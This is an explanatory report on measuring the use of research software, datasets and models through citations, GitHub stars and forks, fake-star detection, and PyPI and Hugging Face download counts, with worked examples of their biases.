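A common scheme sorts citations and mentions into "used", "compared" and "background". Comparisons are the hardest to judge, because a table of results may not show whether the authors ran a rival model or copied its published score.

People can judge fairly reliably whether a paper's authors used the software it mentions. Howison and Bullard had two coders do this for 32 mentions from five articles, a small test, and the agreement score was 0.875 for "used" and 1 for "not used". But the work takes time. The NanoHub project tracked the impact of its software this way, with undergraduates reading the articles and postdoctoral researchers and project leaders reviewing their decisions.

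Sorting mentions of software automatically is less accurate than sorting them by hand. *SoMeSci* (2021), a hand-labelled collection of software mentions in biomedical articles, has four categories: using software, creating it, depositing it somewhere and merely alluding to it. A program trained on the collection was right 77% of the time when it labelled a mention as use, and 68% of the time when it labelled one as an allusion.

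Newer language models can still confuse a passing mention with a substantial one. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature* (2026) tested Codex, NotebookLM and Claude on 102 articles containing the term "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. Human readers had judged that 18 of the articles discussed it substantially and 84 only mentioned it. All three tools recognised the 18, but they also classed 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. They would have reported 52 to 84 substantial articles, roughly three to five times the human count.

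The task was not about software, and different instructions might have produced better results. But the same kind of error would badly inflate a count of users, since passing mentions of a well-known artifact can easily outnumber real uses. A tool that finds every real case and many false ones still narrows down what people need to read, but someone should check a random sample of the papers it accepted before its total goes into a report.

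### Estimating the papers that both searches miss

Suppose a citation search finds 60 papers that used a dataset and a full-text search finds 80, with 40 papers in both. Together, the searches have found 100 papers, and the overlap gives an estimate of how many they missed. The full-text search found 40 of the 60 papers from the citation search, or two thirds. If its 80 papers are also two thirds of all the papers that used the dataset, the total is 120, which is 20 more than the searches found.

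Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. They often use the Chapman estimate, which adds a correction for small numbers:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (61 × 81) / 41 − 1 ≈ 120

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of papers each search found, and m is the number found by both. The result implies that both searches missed about 20 papers that used the dataset.

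The method assumes that a paper found by the first search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is often false, because careful authors tend both to cite a dataset and to name it clearly, while careless authors may do neither. In the invented figures below, the search results are the same as before, but the true total is 200.

| Authors | Papers using the dataset | Found by citation | Found in full text | Found by both |
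|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 55 | 72 | 40 |
| Careless | 100 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 80 | 40 |

The estimate is still 120, because the overlap comes entirely from the careful authors' papers and makes the searches look more thorough than they are. Estimating the groups separately helps only partly. The formula gives about 99 papers for the careful authors, which is nearly right, but only 53 for the careless ones, because the searches found so few of their papers. When two searches tend to find the same papers, the estimate is better read as a minimum.

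The opposite problem occurs when finding a paper one way makes it less likely to turn up the other way. Authors who cited lme4 almost always cited either the official article or the CRAN page, but not both, so treating the two sets of citations as independent searches would be a serious mistake. Only three papers cited both, so the formula would give more than six million users.

False matches can also make the estimate too high. If 18 of the 80 papers from the full-text search had only mentioned the dataset in passing, and none of these were in the overlap, the correct estimate would be (61 × 63) / 41 − 1, or about 93, instead of 120. The SoMeSci program had a similar error rate when it labelled mentions as use. It makes sense to check the matches by hand before estimating how many papers are missing.

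### Use that text searches cannot find

A full-text search can cover only papers whose text is available. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* looked for freely available PDFs from eight leading conferences and journals, and coverage ranged from 47% of indexed papers at one journal to 79% at one conference. Searching only for links to repositories would find even less of the use. Of roughly 1,500 links to other people's repositories, only four explicitly pointed to a tool from another paper, because authors usually cited such tools instead. Most of the links led to popular projects that authors had analysed or used as examples.

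Short names cause false matches. In SoMeSci, "VBA" refers once to Microsoft's programming language Visual Basic for Applications and three times to a toolbox for Bayesian statistics. Afiaz and colleagues had the same problem with DANA, a tool for analysing microRNA that shares its name with unrelated methods. The database they searched also left out formal citations, so a tool that users cited properly could appear less used than one they only named. A distinctive name makes an artifact easier to count, and comparisons between tools should allow for this.

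Much use never appears in a paper. A company may run a model in its products, a teacher may build a course around a dataset, and a research group may abandon a project after months of work with someone else's code. Text searches miss these uses, so artifacts used mainly outside academic research will look less important than they are.

Some mentions in methods sections reflect convention more than choice. In machine learning, authors may run a familiar benchmark because they expect reviewers to ask for it, even if they think another would be a better test. It is right to count them as users, but many such mentions may show only that the benchmark has become a requirement, not that each group found it useful.

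Until it closed in July 2025, Papers with Code, a public, regularly updated website owned by Meta, linked machine learning papers to code, listed the papers that used each dataset and collected published benchmark results in tables. Saved copies of its data still cover older papers, but they can't be used to measure the uptake of anything released since. The records end because the site closed, which doesn't mean that use of the older datasets and code fell.

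## GitHub stars, forks and likes

Searches of papers miss everyone who uses an artifact without publishing anything about it. Counts of stars, forks and likes can include those people, because anyone with an account can star, fork or like an artifact. But each takes only a click or two and doesn't require running the artifact or even downloading it.

GitHub's help page *Saving repositories with stars* describes starring as a way to find a repository again later and to show appreciation to its maintainer. GitHub's *Forks* explains that a fork is a copy of a repository that has its own settings but stays connected to the original, and *Fork a repository* adds that people often use forks to try out changes before proposing them to the original project. The owner of a fork may never change it, and may never download it either, since GitHub stores the copy on its servers. Someone who downloads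 the code directly can use it for years without adding to the fork count. On Hugging Face, a logged-in user can like a model or dataset without loading it.

Developers star projects for several reasons. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Valente, 2018) reports why 791 developers had recently starred one of GitHub's most popular repositories. About 52.5% wanted to show appreciation, 51.1% were bookmarking the project and 36.7% said they used it or had used it. Respondents could give more than one reason, but most didn't mention using the project, though some of them may have used it. Every repository in the sample had at least 1,596 stars, so the percentages may be different for research code.

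In the same survey, 73% of respondents to a second question said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Stars can therefore influence which software people choose, even though many of the people who starred it had not used it.

### The market in fake stars

This influence makes stars worth buying. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists sellers that charged $0.10 to $1.62 per star in July 2024, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100. At the lowest price, 100 stars would have cost $10. By comparison, the median research tool in *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* had six stars. Some developers also trade stars, and a few projects have offered gifts to people who star them. GitHub prohibits all of these practices.

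Startups buy stars to impress investors, and some developers buy them to improve their CVs. Criminals use them to make malware look trustworthy, as in a cryptocurrency theft campaign that Mascellino describes in *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* (2026). Criminals may not need many stars to do this. *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a malicious copy of a well-known project that looked established at a glance with only 63 stars and 18 forks.

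### How StarScout finds suspected fake stars

StarScout, a program by He and colleagues, searches all of GitHub for fake stars. It uses GHArchive, a public record of GitHub activity that includes 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. The program looks for two patterns, which He and colleagues call signatures.

An account matches the low-activity signature if its only recorded activity is starring one repository and at most one other action there on the same day. Real people sometimes sign up, star a project and never return, so StarScout ignores these stars unless a repository has at least 50 of them, a common minimum order for purchased stars.

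The lockstep signature picks out groups of accounts that repeatedly star the same repositories at about the same time. Sellers of stars can produce this pattern because they tend to reuse their accounts and have to deliver each order by a promised date. StarScout looks for at least 50 accounts and at least 10 repositories, where each repository received stars from at least half of the accounts within some 30-day period. Both the period and the accounts that make up the half can differ between repositories. Checking every combination would take far too long, so the program starts from a few repositories and repeatedly adjusts the dates and the group to find the largest match. Facebook has used the same algorithm, CopyCatch, to detect fake likes.

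Neither signature proves that a repository's owner bought stars, because sellers' accounts also star well-known projects, probably to look like ordinary users. StarScout therefore keeps a repository only if suspected fakes make up more than 10% of all its stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of that month's stars.

| Stage | Suspected fake stars | Repositories |
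|---|---|---|
| Low-activity signature | 1.06 million | Not given |
| Lockstep signature | 4.93 million | Not given |
| Both signatures, before filtering | 6.0 million | 26,254 |
| After filtering | 3.81 million | 18,617 |

The six million in the paper's title is the total before filtering. The paper's main results cover the 18,617 repositories that remained and 301,000 accounts that starred them during the suspicious months.

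### How accurate StarScout is

To test how much StarScout misses, He and colleagues ran it on a known malware campaign that had used suspicious accounts to star its repositories. StarScout found 688 of the 847 repositories (81%) and 76% of the accounts.

Testing how many of the flagged stars are really fake is harder, because outsiders can't see evidence such as the accounts' IP addresses. The team instead checked how many of the flagged repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub, which removes fraudulent ones. About 90% of the repositories were gone, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 3.5%. Filtering made a large difference, since only 19% of the accounts flagged before filtering had disappeared.

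Both tests mostly show that StarScout is good at finding malware. GitHub has strong reasons to delete a malicious repository whether or not its stars are fake, so the deletions are weaker evidence about legitimate projects that may have bought stars to look popular. Those projects are mostly among the 1,783 flagged repositories that were still online. Some of these could be innocent, for example if followers of the same newsletter starred many of the same new projects within a few weeks. The paper avoids naming individual repositories unless they are obviously malicious.

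### How common fake stars are

The filtered total is roughly 1% of all stars in the data, but at the peak in July 2024, StarScout flagged 3,499 repositories, or 16.7% of those that received at least 50 stars that month. Few of the flagged repositories reached a wide audience. Only 78 ever appeared in the available records of GitHub's list of trending projects, although those records cover just five programming languages.

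Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. The researchers infer that most of these were probably malware in disguise. They classified every surviving repository that had trended or was linked to a published software package, plus a random sample of 299 others. AI projects made up 16.6% of the classified repositories, second only to spam and phishing at 22.6%. The AI share was 32% among those that had trended and 15% in the random sample, which implies roughly 270 AI projects among all the survivors.

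Many of these AI repositories accompanied academic papers or belonged to startups, so fake stars are a concern for research code. The 16.6% figure covers only flagged repositories that were still online, and the study gives no rate for AI repositories in general, so it does not show that a sixth of AI projects buy stars.

### Whether bought stars attract real ones

He and colleagues also asked whether fake stars attract real attention. They counted the real and fake stars each repository gained every month, and used a regression to predict its real stars from those of earlier months. With the estimates filled in, their preferred model is

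log(real stars this month) = 0.364·log(real stars last month) + 0.148·log(real stars two months ago) + 0.097·log(all real stars up to three months ago) + 0.074·log(fake stars last month) + 0.029·log(fake stars two months ago) − 0.045·log(all fake stars up to three months ago) + repository effect + month effect + error.

The repository effect accounts for lasting differences between projects, such as their quality, and the month effect accounts for changes across GitHub as a whole. Because the variables are logarithms, each coefficient is roughly the percentage change in real stars when that variable is 1% higher. Doubling the number of fake stars in one month is associated with about 5% more real stars the next month (2^0.074 ≈ 1.05) and 2% more the month after. Doubling real stars is associated with 29% more the next month. A repository with twice as many older fake stars gains about 3%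 fewer real stars. The authors conclude that fake stars help a repository gain real stars for less than two months and then reduce them.

This is a correlation, as they acknowledge. An inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and run a project that people soon lose interest in. A startup might buy stars just before a launch that would have attracted attention anyway. The model also treats every star that StarScout missed as real, so late deliveries from the same seller could look like genuine interest. The one-month association appears in every reported version of the model, but the two-month association is close to zero in the versions with four to six months of history.

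Shen and Sood (2026) avoided some of these problems by running an experiment, reported in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*. In spring 2023, they randomly chose 100 of 622 new Python packages to receive stars. People they knew starred all 100, and 25 of the packages also received 50 bought stars each. The median gain over the untouched packages was 19 stars for packages starred only by acquaintances and 69 for those that also received bought stars. Shen and Sood found no detectable effect on downloads over the next five months, or on forks or issues (public reports of bugs and other requests), and no sign that the added stars attracted more.

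Random assignment makes the experiment better evidence about cause and effect than the regression. But with only 25 packages in the bought-star group, it could easily have missed a 5% increase. Real campaigns can also be larger and last longer. Shen and Sood suggest testing AI coding agents too, since an agent that installs packages with little human oversight may rely more on stars than a developer would.

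### Distortion without fraud

Stars can be a poor guide to use even when they are all genuine. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 frameworks for building AI agents, including AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model carry out tasks on its own. AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, after demonstrations spread on social media. That was 61% of all the stars it had by March 2026. Growth slowed sharply within a few months, and Zhang and colleagues suggest one reason was that the program often got stuck in loops and used up its users' paid credits.

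Well-known developers can attract stars at launch for much the same reason. Agent frameworks from OpenAI, Google and Hugging Face each collected between 14,000 and 21,000 stars in their first six months. By March 2026, 438 people had contributed code to OpenAI's framework, fewer than the median of 618 for the 15 projects. The company's name may have attracted as many of the framework's early stars as the software did.

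Lists and tutorials add to the effect by sending new visitors to projects that are already popular. GitHub bases many of its rankings on stars, and news sites publish lists of the fastest-growing repositories. This attention can pass quickly. In one such list, described in Lutkevich's *What repos are trending on GitHub?*, the previous week's leader had dropped to twelfth place as its weekly gain fell from 16,500 stars to 5,300.

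A project's star count doesn't fall when people lose interest, because a star stays until the user who gave it removes it or GitHub deletes it. People who stop using a tool have little reason to remove their star. A large count may therefore reflect a project's past popularity better than its present use.

Hugging Face likes have a similar problem. They accumulate from a model's release, whereas Wu and colleagues counted downloads from only the last 30 days, so an old model could have many likes and few current downloads. This is probably part of the reason they found only a modest rank correlation of 0.36 between the two counts. Automated requests may also have weakened the correlation, since they raise downloads but not likes.

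Wu and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict likes from features of a model's page and files, such as the length of the documentation, the number of files and the size of the model. Given one model from the most-liked 10% and one from the bottom 80%, it would rank them correctly about 85% of the time. Good documentation may attract likes, but the makers of popular models may also have more reason to write it. The classifier was less accurate on models from fields or types of organisation it had not been trained on.

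### Forks of research repositories

Forking takes slightly more commitment than starring, but it is still weak evidence of use. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* examined 309 repositories that researchers had released with their papers. About a third had no forks and at most one star. The median number of forks was two for tools, one for datasets and zero for replication packages, which contain the material needed to repeat a study.

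Datasets averaged more forks than tools (15.7 compared with 13.3) but only half as many stars. The paper suggests that forking may be a convenient way to copy data. However, one dataset had 261 forks, more than a third of all dataset forks, and without it the average would be about 10.

The authors also tried to find out why people had forked the ten most forked repositories. They looked through many of these people's profiles, but most gave too little information. The majority did not appear to be academics, and only a few had an identifiable employer in industry. Even for these repositories, the fork count could not show who was using the code or what for.

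He et al. found that about 7% of the accounts in suspected campaigns did almost nothing but star and fork repositories, and they believe some merchants sell both stars and forks.

### Checks a reader can make

GitHub lets anyone see which accounts have starred a public repository, and its data service gives the date of each star. A sudden jump in stars is easier to explain if it follows a release, a conference talk or a news story. If it doesn't, the accounts involved are worth a closer look. A smooth history does not rule out a problem, because the service keeps no record of removed stars. Shen and Sood had to save the counts every day to track the stars they had bought.

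Bought stars may come from accounts that are all about the same age. The accounts in Shen and Sood's experiment were all created around 20 April 2023, about three weeks before the purchase. Bought stars may also come from accounts with little other activity. In He and colleagues' suspected campaigns, 78% of the accounts did almost nothing except star repositories. But another 15% also created repositories and added code, and some of these were impossible to tell from real users.

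Simple rules can also flag real people. Zhang and colleagues marked a star as anomalous if it met at least two of three conditions: the account was no more than seven days old, its profile was empty, or the repository received at least 50 stars in the same hour. By this rule, 16.8% of AutoGPT's stars were anomalous. But AutoGPT averaged about 155 stars an hour throughout April 2023, so a real user with an empty profile would usually have been flagged. Empty profiles are also common, accounting for 56% of the stars on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and 28% of those on AutoGPT. It is more informative to compare accounts from a sudden jump with accounts that starred the same repository in a quiet month.

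Contributions from outsiders are better evidence of use, because people who fix a program have often tried to use it. Zhang and colleagues counted 41 contributors per 1,000 stars for LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building on language models, and 9 for AutoGPT. This ratio can understate contributions to famous projects. AutoGPT had 1,716 contributors, more than any of the other frameworks except LangChain, but its ratio is low largely because it has so many stars.

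It also helps to check where contributors work and whether they come back. Microsoft's Agent Framework kept 69% of its early contributors, the highest share in the study, but 58% of them appeared connected to Microsoft. At LangChain, about 45% returned within a year, and almost none had a visible link to the company behind it. LangChain's contributors are therefore more likely to have had their own reasons for using the software.

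AI tools have made contributions less reliable as a sign of use. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, the maintainer Neil (2026) complains that people can now ask a language model to find a project, identify a problem and submit a fix without using the software. Some contributors may also be fake. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) lists spoofed contributors and abusive automatic updates among the kinds of abuse found on GitHub. Repeated contributions over several months, with replies to maintainers' questions, are stronger evidence of use.

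Issues can show that someone has tried to run the code. In the software engineering repositories, 36% of first issues were about installing or building the software, and 28% were about bugs found during use. A detailed error message from a stranger is often better evidence of use than hundreds of stars. Checking who opened the issues is important because in some of these repositories the authors had written most or all of them. A lack of issues proves little, especially for a dataset or short script that people may not need to ask questions about. Only about a third of the research repositories had received any issues or proposed changes.

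## Download and dataset load counts

Most people who run an artifact never open an issue or star its repository, but they still have to get the files. The server that supplies the files logs each request, and download counts come from these logs.

### How registries turn requests into counts

PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, uses a program called Linehaul to record every download as a row in a public database. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, each row includes the time, the project, the version and the program that made the request, such as pip, Python's standard installer. Anyone can filter a project's rows or count them for a chosen period. In one of the guide's examples, the testing tool pytest had 26.2 million downloads in 30 days, 24.3 million of them through pip. PyPI doesn't show the totals on its project pages, partly because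 it considers them highly inaccurate. A bug in Linehaul also made totals from before 26 July 2018 about a tenth of what they should have been.

The JavaScript registry npm adds one to a package's count whenever its server successfully sends the package file. As npm's *numeric precision matters* explains, the total includes downloads by automated build servers, by robots that download every package for analysis, and by mirrors, which are copies of the registry on other organisations' servers. npm decided not to filter these out because filtering is difficult and because, for a testing tool, automated downloads are a sign of real use.

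PyPI and npm download counts miss most repeat installs on the same machine, because pip and npm keep local copies of downloaded packages. Someone who uses a package on a laptop every day for a year may add only one download per version. Each new disposable cloud machine starts with no saved copies, so installing the package there adds another download. Frequent releases also raise the count, since everyone who updates downloads the package again.

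### The rule for Hugging Face models

A model on Hugging Face can consist of dozens of files, so counting every file download would greatly exaggerate its use. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts only requests for a few "query files" chosen for each type of model. By default, these are small configuration files, usually config.json. Some software libraries have their own rule. For the nemo library, every file ending in ".nemo" counts.

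Another exception covers GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file. Before Hugging Face made this exception, at least one popular GGUF model showed zero downloads, because people who fetched the model file directly never requested config.json. Hugging Face now counts each download of a GGUF file. Most people download only one file, but someone who copies a repository with eight versions of a model adds eight downloads.

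Both GET and HEAD requests for a query file count as downloads. A GET request retrieves the file, while a HEAD request retrieves only details about it, such as its size. A program can therefore raise a model's download count by checking a query file's details without downloading the file.

### The rule for datasets, and how it changed in September 2024

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently. Under the rule in its *Datasets Download Stats*, all the files that one IP address requests from a dataset within five minutes count as a single download. Without this grouping, one person downloading a dataset split into 500 files could add 500 to its count. But people can share an IP address, so a class of 40 students who fetch a dataset at the same moment through their university's address may count as one download. One person may also count several times if a slow connection spreads their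 requests over more than five minutes.

Before September 2024, Hugging Face counted calls to load_dataset, a function in its Python library for datasets. It excluded calls from its own automated tests. It counted a call even if the data was on someone else's server, but didn't count downloads through the website or with general tools such as wget.

Suppose three researchers each run 40 jobs a day, and each job downloads a dataset to a new cloud machine with its own address. In 30 days they produce 3 × 40 × 30 = 3,600 downloads, or 1,200 per person. A laboratory of 200 people downloads the same dataset once through the website and uses it every day from a shared drive, which produces one download, or 0.005 per person. This 240,000-fold difference comes from how each group downloads the data and is unrelated to how much anyone relies on it.

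The table compares these cases under both rules, along with two others. It assumes that each job calls load_dataset once.

| Activity over 30 days | Users | Old count (load_dataset calls) | Current count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 jobs a day, each on a machine with its own address | 3 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| The same jobs, all starting together each day behind one shared address | 3 | 3,600 | 30 |
| One copy through the website for a whole laboratory | 200 | 0 | 1 |
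| One script that loads ten parts of the dataset within five minutes | 1 | 10 | 1 |

A chart that starts before September 2024 and continues after it therefore combines two different measures. The count could fall because repeated loads are now merged, or rise because manual downloads are now included, even if nobody changed their behaviour. No single conversion factor can correct this, since the effect depends on how each dataset's users obtain it. It is safer to treat the two periods as separate series.

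Repeated loads may have had a large effect on the old totals. Hugging Face's *Top Contributors* ranked individuals by the new downloads of their datasets each month. In May 2024 the leader had 13.6 million and the next person had 448,000. A widely used testing program may have caused the gap by loading the leader's datasets piece by piece on every run, but Hugging Face did not explain it.

### The totals that fell in June 2026

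Hugging Face publishes two download counts for each model, one for the last 30 days and one for all time. The 30-day count falls when a busy day drops out of the period. An all-time count should only rise, but in June 2026 a user who saved these counts daily found that several had fallen.

| Model | 8 June 2026 | 13 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
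| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

A user reported on Hugging Face's forum that the all-time download counts of several public models were falling from day to day (*downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, 2026). A staff member replied that the team knew about the issue and was working on it, but did not give a cause. Other participants suggested several possible causes, including the removal of automated traffic, a change in the counting rules and a software fault. Removing automated traffic would have made the totals more accurate, whereas a fault could have made them less accurate.

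Estimating daily downloads by subtracting each day's total from the next day's would have given negative numbers that week. One participant advised recording a fall in the total as a revision instead of changing it to zero. The revisions also differed between models, so they affect comparisons. The ratio of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's downloads to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by about 8% in five days, even though both totals fell.

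### Which comparisons the counts support

Hugging Face's *HF Data for Research* recommends download counts for studying broad trends, adoption over time and the relative use of different resources, but describes them as less reliable for fine-grained rankings or absolute comparisons. By this advice, a model with 20 million downloads is probably more widely used than one with 200,000, but a model with 1.1 million may not be more widely used than one with 1 million.

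Even a large difference in download counts can mislead if Hugging Face counts the two models differently. *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post for researchers by Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite (yjernite), points out that the tracked files vary with a model's architecture, the kind of data it handles and how its makers compressed it. Jernite also mentions VPNs, cloud machines with changing addresses, and spam that Hugging Face may remove only after counting it. The post recommends treating the counts as a noisy variable and allowing for the noise when presenting results.

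Loïc Estève, a developer at the software company Probabl, is more cautious about PyPI download counts. In his talk *PyPI in the face*, he accepts their use in grant applications and as a rough guide to general trends, but calls it misleading to use them to compare two packages or to explain why downloads rose. His main example is the machine learning library scikit-learn, which needs the package joblib to run. Joblib should therefore have at least as many downloads as scikit-learn, but in May 2025 scikit-learn had 102 million downloads on PyPI and joblib had 87 million.

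On conda, a separate distributor of Python packages, joblib was ahead by about 20%, as expected. Estève suggests that pip may sometimes download several versions of scikit-learn while looking for one compatible with a user's other packages, but he hasn't confirmed this. PyPI's download counts put these two packages in the wrong order, so a 20% lead for one of two competing packages isn't good evidence that more people use it.

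### How analysts clean the data

*The ATOM Report* follows about 1,500 language models and combines two sets of Hugging Face download data. For November 2023 to early July 2025, it uses figures that Hugging Face supplied for six leading developers. Since then, the analysts have recorded the public totals for all models daily.

They cleaned the older data with an outlier filter based on the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. For example, if a model had between 8,000 and 12,000 downloads on the middle half of days, the range would be 4,000. With the report's multiplier of 2.5, the usual form of the rule would flag any day above 12,000 + 2.5 × 4,000 = 22,000 downloads. The filter removes bursts from faulty scripts, but it can also remove a real rush of interest on launch day.

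The analysts didn't apply the filter to data from August 2025 onwards, and added the unfiltered monthly increases to the filtered total. Some of the apparent growth after that date could come from spikes that the filter would have removed. This affects one of the report's main results, that total downloads grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, from 339 million to 2.04 billion. The growth is so large that the change in method probably doesn't explain most of it, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

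*Economies of Open Intelligence*, some of whose authors work at Hugging Face, could clean the data more thoroughly because it used the company's internal records. It counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of the downloads. Many of its results also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because old models continue to attract automated traffic. For example, the tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically download OPT-125M, a small model that few people otherwise use.

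The one-year limit makes sense for tracking which new models people are choosing, but it would be a poor way to measure the lasting value of a research artifact. If laboratories still relied on a model after five years, the count would exclude the last four years of use.

Outsiders can't repeat all of this cleaning. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the ordinary figures are not adjusted for repeat downloads by the same user. Organisations on the most expensive plan can pay extra for a log of every request, with coded user IDs and addresses, but only for artifacts they published.

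Details of the cleaning can also get lost when others repeat a result. Hugging Face (2026), in a review of the state of open source, attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the same percentage for 2,875 models, counting every model that ranked in the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. Hugging Face probably mistook the weekly number of models for the total.

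### Allowing for the size of a model

Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), account for about 75% of downloads in *The ATOM Report*. They are cheaper to run, and developers often use them in automated tests. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral.

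The report's authors designed the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to compare each model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D(m, t) is the number of downloads model m has received by t days after its release, and C₁₀(b, t) is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among leading models in m's size group, b. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-placed model had at that age. The score uses tenth place instead of the average because one extremely popular model can raise the average about tenfold.

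Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-ranked model with 1 to 5 billion parameters had 500,000, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 2.4 million / 500,000 = 4.8. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS 120B had only slightly more downloads after 30 days, 2.7 million, but scored 13.1 because few models of its size are downloaded that much.

The metric corrects for model size but not for growth in the market. Several of the leading models in GPT-OSS 120B's size group date from 2024, when far fewer people were downloading models. A new model may therefore beat their first-month totals without being unusually popular for its time. The metric also doesn't separate downloads by people from automated ones, so a model that many companies use in automated tests can get a high score.

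Early scores can also be a poor guide to later downloads. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days and a score of 0.59, which the report describes as underperforming. By 23 May 2026 it had 16 million, the fourth-highest total among the largest models. Its users may have arrived late, or a few automated systems may have started to request it repeatedly, and the download count alone can't distinguish between the two.

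### Whether other data agree with downloads

*The ATOM Report* gives no correlation coefficient to support its claim that other usage data agree with downloads. Its main independent source is OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to models run by various companies. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, which is much closer to actual use than a download count.

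Both sources show a broad shift from American to Chinese models. Chinese models had 56% of all tracked downloads by March 2026, and their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. Counts of derivative models follow the same trend.

An individual developer's download count often doesn't match its share of tokens on OpenRouter. Meta's Llama models had the second-highest download total, 476 million, but their token share had fallen to zero by August 2025. DeepSeek had 128 million downloads in January 2026 but 31.1% of the tokens. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash rose from zero to 27.2% of the tokens within about a month of its release, without a matching rise in downloads.

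Some of these differences are unsurprising. Llama's total includes downloads from years when it was more popular, while the token shares are monthly. OpenRouter's data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so a model listed as "zero" may have ranked eleventh. Most people can't afford to run a very large model such as MiMo-V2-Flash themselves, and a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers.

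*Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected OpenRouter as a measure of use because its range of models and customers is limited and its figures favour models that are hard to obtain through other services. The claim of strong agreement therefore holds for the regional trend, but the evidence doesn't support it for particular developers or models. OpenRouter data can't be used to test the claim for datasets or for small research models that the service doesn't offer.

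### Automated builds and mirrors

PyPI's log includes a field that marks downloads from automated builds, known as continuous integration (CI). In *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, a discussion among Python developers, one participant checked a slide from a 2024 conference talk and found that CI accounted for 27% of downloads on a single day, not the more than 80% that another had recalled. The monthly share was usually between 10% and 30% for the web frameworks Django and Wagtail, and between 20% and 50% for FastAPI.

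These figures probably understate automation. The installer marks a download as CI only if it finds certain settings on the machine, and many automated jobs lack them. Estève found the mark on only 10–15% of scikit-learn's downloads, but more than half of the downloads on one day in May 2025 came from Amazon Linux, an operating system mainly for Amazon's cloud. The library had about 100 million downloads a month, while its website had 1.2 million visitors.

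The most downloaded version of scikit-learn in 2025 was more than three years old. It works with Python 3.7, which stopped receiving updates in 2023, and 92.4% of downloads for that version of Python came from an older release of Amazon Linux. Forgotten cloud jobs that rebuild the same outdated system every day would explain this pattern. Estève offers a similar explanation but calls it "highly hypothetical".

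A small number of organisations can cause most of a registry's traffic. *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (Pam, 2026) reproduces an article from The Register about Maven Central, the main registry for Java. Brian Fox, who oversees the registry, reported that fewer than 1% of IP addresses accounted for 82% of demand. Many companies were downloading the same packages repeatedly instead of keeping their own copies. Some addresses represent thousands of employees, so the figure doesn't measure how many people use the packages, but it shows how much a few badly configured systems can add to download counts.

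Mirrors affect download counts most for new or little-used packages. Bandersnatch, the usual program for copying PyPI, made only 0.23% of all downloads on a day that one participant in the Python discussion checked. But it copies obscure packages as well as popular ones. Estève's figures for skore, a new tool from his company, show how this can distort a small total.

| Source of skore downloads | March 2025 | June 2025 |
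|---|---|---|
| pip and uv, the two main installers | 642 | 2,625 |
| Bandersnatch (mirrors) | 771 | 513 |
| Browsers, other programs and unknown | 801 | 532 |
| Total | 2,214 | 3,670 |

Total downloads rose by 66% in three months, while downloads through the main installers quadrupled. In March, the main installers accounted for only 29% of all downloads. A researcher whose new package gets 2,000 downloads in its first month may therefore have far fewer than 2,000 users.

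The website PyPI Stats excludes downloads by four known mirroring programs for this reason, but its *FAQs* say that it counts CI downloads. The FAQs also note that mirrors can hide use of popular packages, because PyPI has no record of how many people installed a package from a mirror.

### Deliberate repeated requests

Download counts are easy to inflate on purpose. In *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025) found a free tool that repeatedly downloads npm packages to raise their counts. They found no sign that npm limits how many downloads it counts from one IP address, and suggested counting only one per package per day from each address. This would make cheating harder, but it would also count genuine users who share an address as one.

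Hugging Face's five-minute rule limits how much one address can inflate a dataset's download count. If the five-minute periods are fixed, one address could still add up to 288 downloads a day, or 8,640 in 30 days. Hugging Face's published rule for models doesn't group downloads this way.

In June 2023, Shen and Sood tested whether inflated download counts attract real users. They randomly chose 4,814 PyPI packages with at least five downloads and used a script to download each one 100 times over six days. They set pip to ignore its saved copies so that every request would reach the server. By the end, the median package in this group had 83 more downloads than the median of 19,102 untouched packages.

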